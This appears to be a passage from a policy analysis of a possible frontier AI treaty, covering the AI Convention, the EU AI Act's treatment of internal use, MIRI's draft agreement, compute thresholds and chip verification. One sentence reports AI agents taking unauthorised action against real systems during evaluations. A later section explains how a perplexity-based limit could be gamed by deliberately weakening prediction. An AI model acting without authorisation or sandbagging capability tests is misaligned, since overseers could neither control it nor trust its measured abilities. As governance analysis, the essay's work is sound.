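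The convention can still cover a frontier model as it covers any other AI system, but a government has to work out from general words what it owes. The same pattern appears in national rules. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, and only the EU imposes a binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. South Korea comes closest, with binding duties to assess and manage risk. The team built its framework partly from the EU's AI Act and acknowledges that this favours the EU in any comparison.

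*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) agrees that the AI Convention does not address the risk of human extinction, but argues that every state already has a legal duty to regulate AI that might threaten human survival. It bases this duty on the right to life combined with the precautionary principle, under which states should not postpone action against a serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. Lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, as the paper recognises. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would have to decide which laws a state should have passed. The Dutch judges in the climate case could take a percentage from years of scientific reports and conference decisions, but no comparable figure exists for the risk of extinction from AI.

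### One duty, four developers

To see the convention's limits, suppose a treaty is meant to make developers test each new model for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon, before their own staff use it for real work.

The timing matters because companies often use models for months before the public can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company can also use a model to help build its successor and never release it.

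The closest provision in the AI Convention is Article 16, which calls on Parties to require testing, where appropriate, before a system becomes available for first use. But the research exclusion in Article 3(3) covers systems not yet "made available for use". If that phrase is read narrowly, to mean only release to outsiders, the duty doesn't apply to a company that never releases its model.

Each state's choice about private companies then matters, as does whether it has ratified. The last two columns assume the convention is in force.

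| Developer's home | Status in the AI Convention | Do the main duties cover the company? | Where the testing duty drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Party | Yes, through the AI Act | At the research exclusion, on the narrow reading; otherwise, possibly, at the limits of the AI Act |
| Norway | Signatory | Yes, if it ratifies on its declared terms | At ratification, then at the research exclusion on the narrow reading |
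| Ukraine | Signatory | No, since it chose "other appropriate measures" | At ratification, then at the choice on companies, because a voluntary code could be enough |
| United States | Signatory, with no declaration | Undecided | At ratification |

In the EU, the answer also depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that only its developer uses, which Pistillo calls an open question. The Act applies to AI systems once a company puts them into service, which includes supplying them "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, however, it refers only to placing them on the market, and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then.

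Pistillo's most persuasive argument relies on recital 97, an explanatory paragraph in the Act. Under this recital, a company's model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Most internal use probably meets this condition, because a model needs surrounding software before it can write code or run experiments. The Act would then cover the model behind an internal coding agent at a company's Paris office.

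The same recital suggests the opposite for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that its work on the next model qualifies. If staff used the model only in California and none of its output reached Europe, the Act would probably not apply.

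The developer can better predict its duties if it plans a European release. Under the code of practice, signatories should assess the risks of models that the Act covers throughout the models' lives, including during development.

Norway would face fewer of these questions, since its declaration does not refer to the AI Act.

The United States would have no treaty obligations to the other Parties, but the law most explicit about internal use is California's Senate Bill 53. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own models, and it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law does not prescribe the exact test in this example, but a Californian developer would find it hard to argue that internal use was outside the regulator's authority.

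### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal for a frontier treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its fifteen articles, with commentary, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop developers, possibly for decades, from advancing towards superintelligence, AI far smarter than people at every mental task. The institute, an American organisation, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods.

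The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. It therefore treats any unauthorised development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to prove the size of the training run.

The next table compares its limits with those in existing law and gives the time a run would take on 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and on 100,000 of them. The times assume the chip's top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so real runs take longer.

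| Training operations | What happens above this level | 16 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft: inspectors must approve the run | 1 week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Draft: no further training of an existing model | 10 weeks | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft: no training of a new model | 2 years | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 20 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | California: the model counts as a frontier model | 200 years | 12 days |

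Under the draft, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 of these chips outside a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register larger clusters, would update the register at least every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A group with a cluster just under that size would need about two years for a banned training run, long enough for somebody to notice or for the group to give up. But it could exceed the draft's limit on further training of an existing model in about ten weeks. Monitors would have no direct view of this violation, so the draft is weakest at preventing people from modifying models that anyone can already download.

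Training runs between the lower and upper limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use only techniques from an approved list. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, and relies on interviews with researchers, auditors inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers to detect violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

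The two leading powers, the United States and China, would have lighter obligations than other countries on surprise inspections, because either could block an inspection of itself. Inspecting a suspect site without warning needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of those two countries. The chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. The two powers would instead rely on their own intelligence agencies and on inspectors at declared sites. Other governments would lack these safeguards, and the draft would send everything its technical body collects to Washington and Beijing.

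Under the draft, enforcement starts with sanctions and may escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, including those of states that never joined. The draft invokes Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A Party might agree in advance to such strikes on its own territory, but states outside the treaty have not agreed to them, and many governments would refuse to sign a text that appeared to license attacks on non-parties.

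Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI, the American lead and some commercial secrets, that governments could abuse its surveillance powers, and that there is no political will for it. An appendix sketches one path towards the agreement, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by yearly confidential disclosures about the most consequential AI systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, likewise borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to halt dangerous development.

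### Checking a limit on computation

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a three-stage scheme that would let inspectors learn what a country has trained on its chips.

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to prove how it produced those weights.
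3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can assemble a large hidden stock.

An inspector who found a snapshot without matching records would have evidence of an undeclared run. In principle, the developer could prove its case without revealing the model or its data. The scheme needs chips that resist tampering by a government, which are much harder to build than chips with ordinary security.

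Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand covert cheating by a capable state. By late 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such mechanisms exist, their scheme depends on inspectors with physical access, records of electricity use, satellite images and informants. These methods should find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but governments would have to look much harder to find twenty sites with a few hundred chips each.

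### Red lines

A narrower approach would ban specific dangerous uses or behaviors without restricting most AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such bans, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. It defines red lines as "AI uses or behaviors deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances" (quoted in Schwab et al.). With less than a month left before that deadline, governments have not agreed on any.

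The breadth of that phrase would be a problem in a treaty, because a ban on a use and a ban on a behaviour need different enforcement. Schwab and colleagues separate three targets for a ban:

- **A capability**, for example a model that can copy itself to other computers without permission. Somebody has to test for it before release.
- **A use**, for example running a mass surveillance system with AI. Somebody has to police the user.
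- **An outcome**, for example an AI-caused failure of a power grid. Companies have to report incidents and pay for them afterwards.

In the twenty jurisdictions, prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. Legislators know how to regulate conduct. A ban on a frontier model's capabilities can apply before any harm occurs, but it depends on tests that can miss a banned capability. The tests also carry risks, and in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems and people. A treaty that required such tests would need rules for containing them.

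### OpenAI, Anthropic and perplexity

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested measure, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text.

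To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would score 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction.

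Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

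The criticism is strong if perplexity is to serve as a legal limit. A developer could comply with a model that predicted the test passages badly but worked well otherwise. It could train the model to do slightly worse on that kind of text. It could also stop improving prediction early and gain ability through reinforcement learning, which need not lower perplexity at all. Having an independent body keep the test passages secret would make the first method harder but would not prevent the second.

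Perplexity still has an advantage over computation because it would reflect improvements from a training method that used fewer operations. But a developer knows how much computation a run will use before it begins, and inspectors can estimate the amount from chips and electricity. A treaty could use a training computation threshold to decide which models need testing, and a set of changing, partly secret tests of dangerous abilities to decide what the developer may do next. Perplexity could be one of several warning signs. Its failure as a sole limit does not refute OpenAI's broader idea of stopping at agreed levels until safeguards are ready.

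The OpenAI proposal concerned companies, so governments would still have to turn any agreed limit into law.

### Eight clauses, weak and strong

The table below pairs invented clauses that many governments could sign with versions that other Parties could enforce. The last column is a judgement based on earlier negotiations, since nobody has negotiated this treaty.

| Choice | Weak clause | Stronger clause | Likely cost in signatures |
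|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "Each Party shall address risks from private developers" | "Each Party shall bind every developer in its jurisdiction by law, public or private" | The United States at first; perhaps others without a national AI law |
| Threshold | "Highly capable models" | "Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and others listed in the annex" | Few at 10²⁶; many more if the treaty banned runs above 10²⁴ |
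| Security exemption | "This treaty does not apply to national security" | "A Party may protect military secrets but shall declare the computing capacity it exempts" | Nuclear powers and several EU governments |
| Unreleased models | "This treaty applies from public release" | "It applies from first use, including use by the developer's own staff" | Mainly the United States and China |
| Inspection | "Parties shall exchange information, as appropriate" | "Inspectors may visit declared sites, and suspect sites unless three quarters of the council objects" | Probably the United States, Russia and China, unless the terms protect their secrets |
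| Updating | "Amendments need the consent of every Party" | "The technical body may change the annex; if a Party objects, the Parties vote" | Some governments whose parliaments want to approve each new duty |
| Entry into force | "After any five ratifications" | "After ratification by the United States, China and ten others" | None directly, but either country could block the treaty |
| Withdrawal | "Three months' notice" | "Twelve months' notice, with large clusters monitored until removed or disabled" | States that expect to need an exit, including the leading powers |

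The testing duty from the worked example needs only the first, second and fourth of the stronger clauses, which together could read: "Each Party shall prohibit developers in its jurisdiction from using a covered model for any purpose, including their own work, until they have tested it for the capabilities in the annex and reported the results to a national regulator."

That sentence would bind a company in Paris, Oslo, Kyiv or San Francisco in the same way, provided its government had ratified the treaty. A Party without such a law would be in breach, and any other Party could discover this by reading its statutes, as with the Budapest Convention. A company that secretly skipped the test would be much harder to catch, but hidden chemical leaks are also hard to detect, and states still pass laws against hiding them. American negotiators would find the sentence easier to accept than most of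 the other stronger clauses, because California already regulates internal use. Companies would still object to the delay, particularly if their foreign competitors faced none.

A treaty with a higher threshold for training computation would lose fewer signatories but cover fewer models. An outright ban above 10²⁴ operations would have stopped the Chinese developer DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which took about three times as many. Schwab and colleagues estimate that the leading developers in France and Canada would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. The French and Canadian governments could therefore support a strict duty that fell on American and Chinese companies but not on their own leading developers, and the American and Chinese governments would have fair reason to be suspicious.

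The national security exemption is probably the hardest clause to tighten. Scher and colleagues accept that armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse ordinary monitoring of their data centres, and would let the coalition use different methods there, but they still insist on proof that nobody is training a banned model. A much less demanding rule would require states to declare their total exempt capacity, much as they must give notice when they withdraw nuclear fuel from inspection. This would at least stop a government from moving a whole civilian programme into a military building without any record, though it would not reveal what the exempt chips were doing.

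The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states, and took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. A frontier AI treaty that required both countries to ratify would give each a veto, but one that took effect without them would not cover most frontier developers. One compromise is to let duties such as national reporting start early among willing states and delay any cap on training until both countries have joined.

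The draft by Scher and colleagues asks a withdrawing state to remove or disable its large chip clusters before its twelve-month notice period ends. A government leaving in order to build a banned model would keep its clusters, as North Korea kept its plutonium. The commentary therefore mentions hardware controls that would not depend on the state's goodwill, such as off switches that both the United States and China could operate, or chips that stop working unless several Parties renew their licence. These would be far stronger than a notice period, but it is hard to imagine either country's army relying on computers that the other country could turn off.

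### The objections

Secrecy is a sound objection to inspections that would expose model weights or training code. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for developers seeking approval to provide all their training code and data, though it forbids inspectors to remove data from the site. A state could still reasonably fear that a rival's engineers would remember what they read.

Most of the stronger clauses do not need such access. Chip registers and electricity records show capacity but reveal little about a model's design, and Shavit's scheme aims to let a developer prove the size of a training run without handing over the model. Capability tests can run on the developer's own machines, with outsiders seeing the questions and scores. Less access leaves more room for cheating, so governments would have to choose how much uncertainty to tolerate.

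American politics is a more immediate obstacle. Schwab and colleagues cite the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that international instruments cannot bind a federal government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Brussels hopes this will make a worldwide agreement on AI easier to reach, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. But a treaty would still need many Republican votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate, and only the president can ratify it.

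Congress can also approve an international agreement by an ordinary joint resolution of both chambers. It did so in 1972 for the first American-Soviet limits on missile launchers, but President Nixon had negotiated those limits and wanted them approved. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the EU is pursuing rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Those forums could prepare definitions and tests for a later administration, but their output would probably not be binding.

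A treaty without the United States could still affect American companies that sell to its Parties. The Parties could bar any model that its developer had not tested before using it internally, and a test done once for Europe serves every market. This would not work for a model that the developer never sells, as in the worked example. The threat of exclusion would also be weak if the Parties made up only a small market.

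If China did not join, the treaty would put its members at a greater disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose pressing China and other non-Parties to join by denying them access to advanced chips. The Montreal Protocol on ozone similarly restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states outside it, and eventually every UN member joined. AI is a harder case, because ozone-friendly substitutes were available and China can make some AI chips of its own.

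China joins treaties that also limit its rivals. It belongs to the chemical weapons treaty and admits inspectors, and in 2024 its president and the American president affirmed, though not in a treaty, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A duty to test models would restrict China less than a cap on training, and would not require it to accept a permanent American lead. If China stayed out, its developers could publish untested models for anyone to download, and a ban on sales in other countries would do little to stop that.

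The objection that drafting can answer least completely is that computation thresholds quickly become obsolete. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After two years, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations would do what once took 10²⁵, and a fixed threshold would miss models as able as those it was written for. Progress can also jump, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saved about as much computation at once as two ordinary years of progress.

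An annex solves part of the problem. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. A general duty in the main text could fill gaps between revisions by covering any model with a listed dangerous capability, whatever its size. Similarly, the general ban on chemical weapons covered Novichoks before they were added to the lists.

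But lowering the limit every year eventually changes whom the treaty affects. At the estimated rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations in a little over four years to stop models of the same ability. Sixteen chips can complete a run of that size in a week, so inspectors would have to move from large data centres to small offices. Scher and colleagues would avoid this by restricting research that reduces the computation needed for training, though they acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A treaty that only required testing would not need this restriction, but over time it would miss more of the smaller developers able to build dangerous models.
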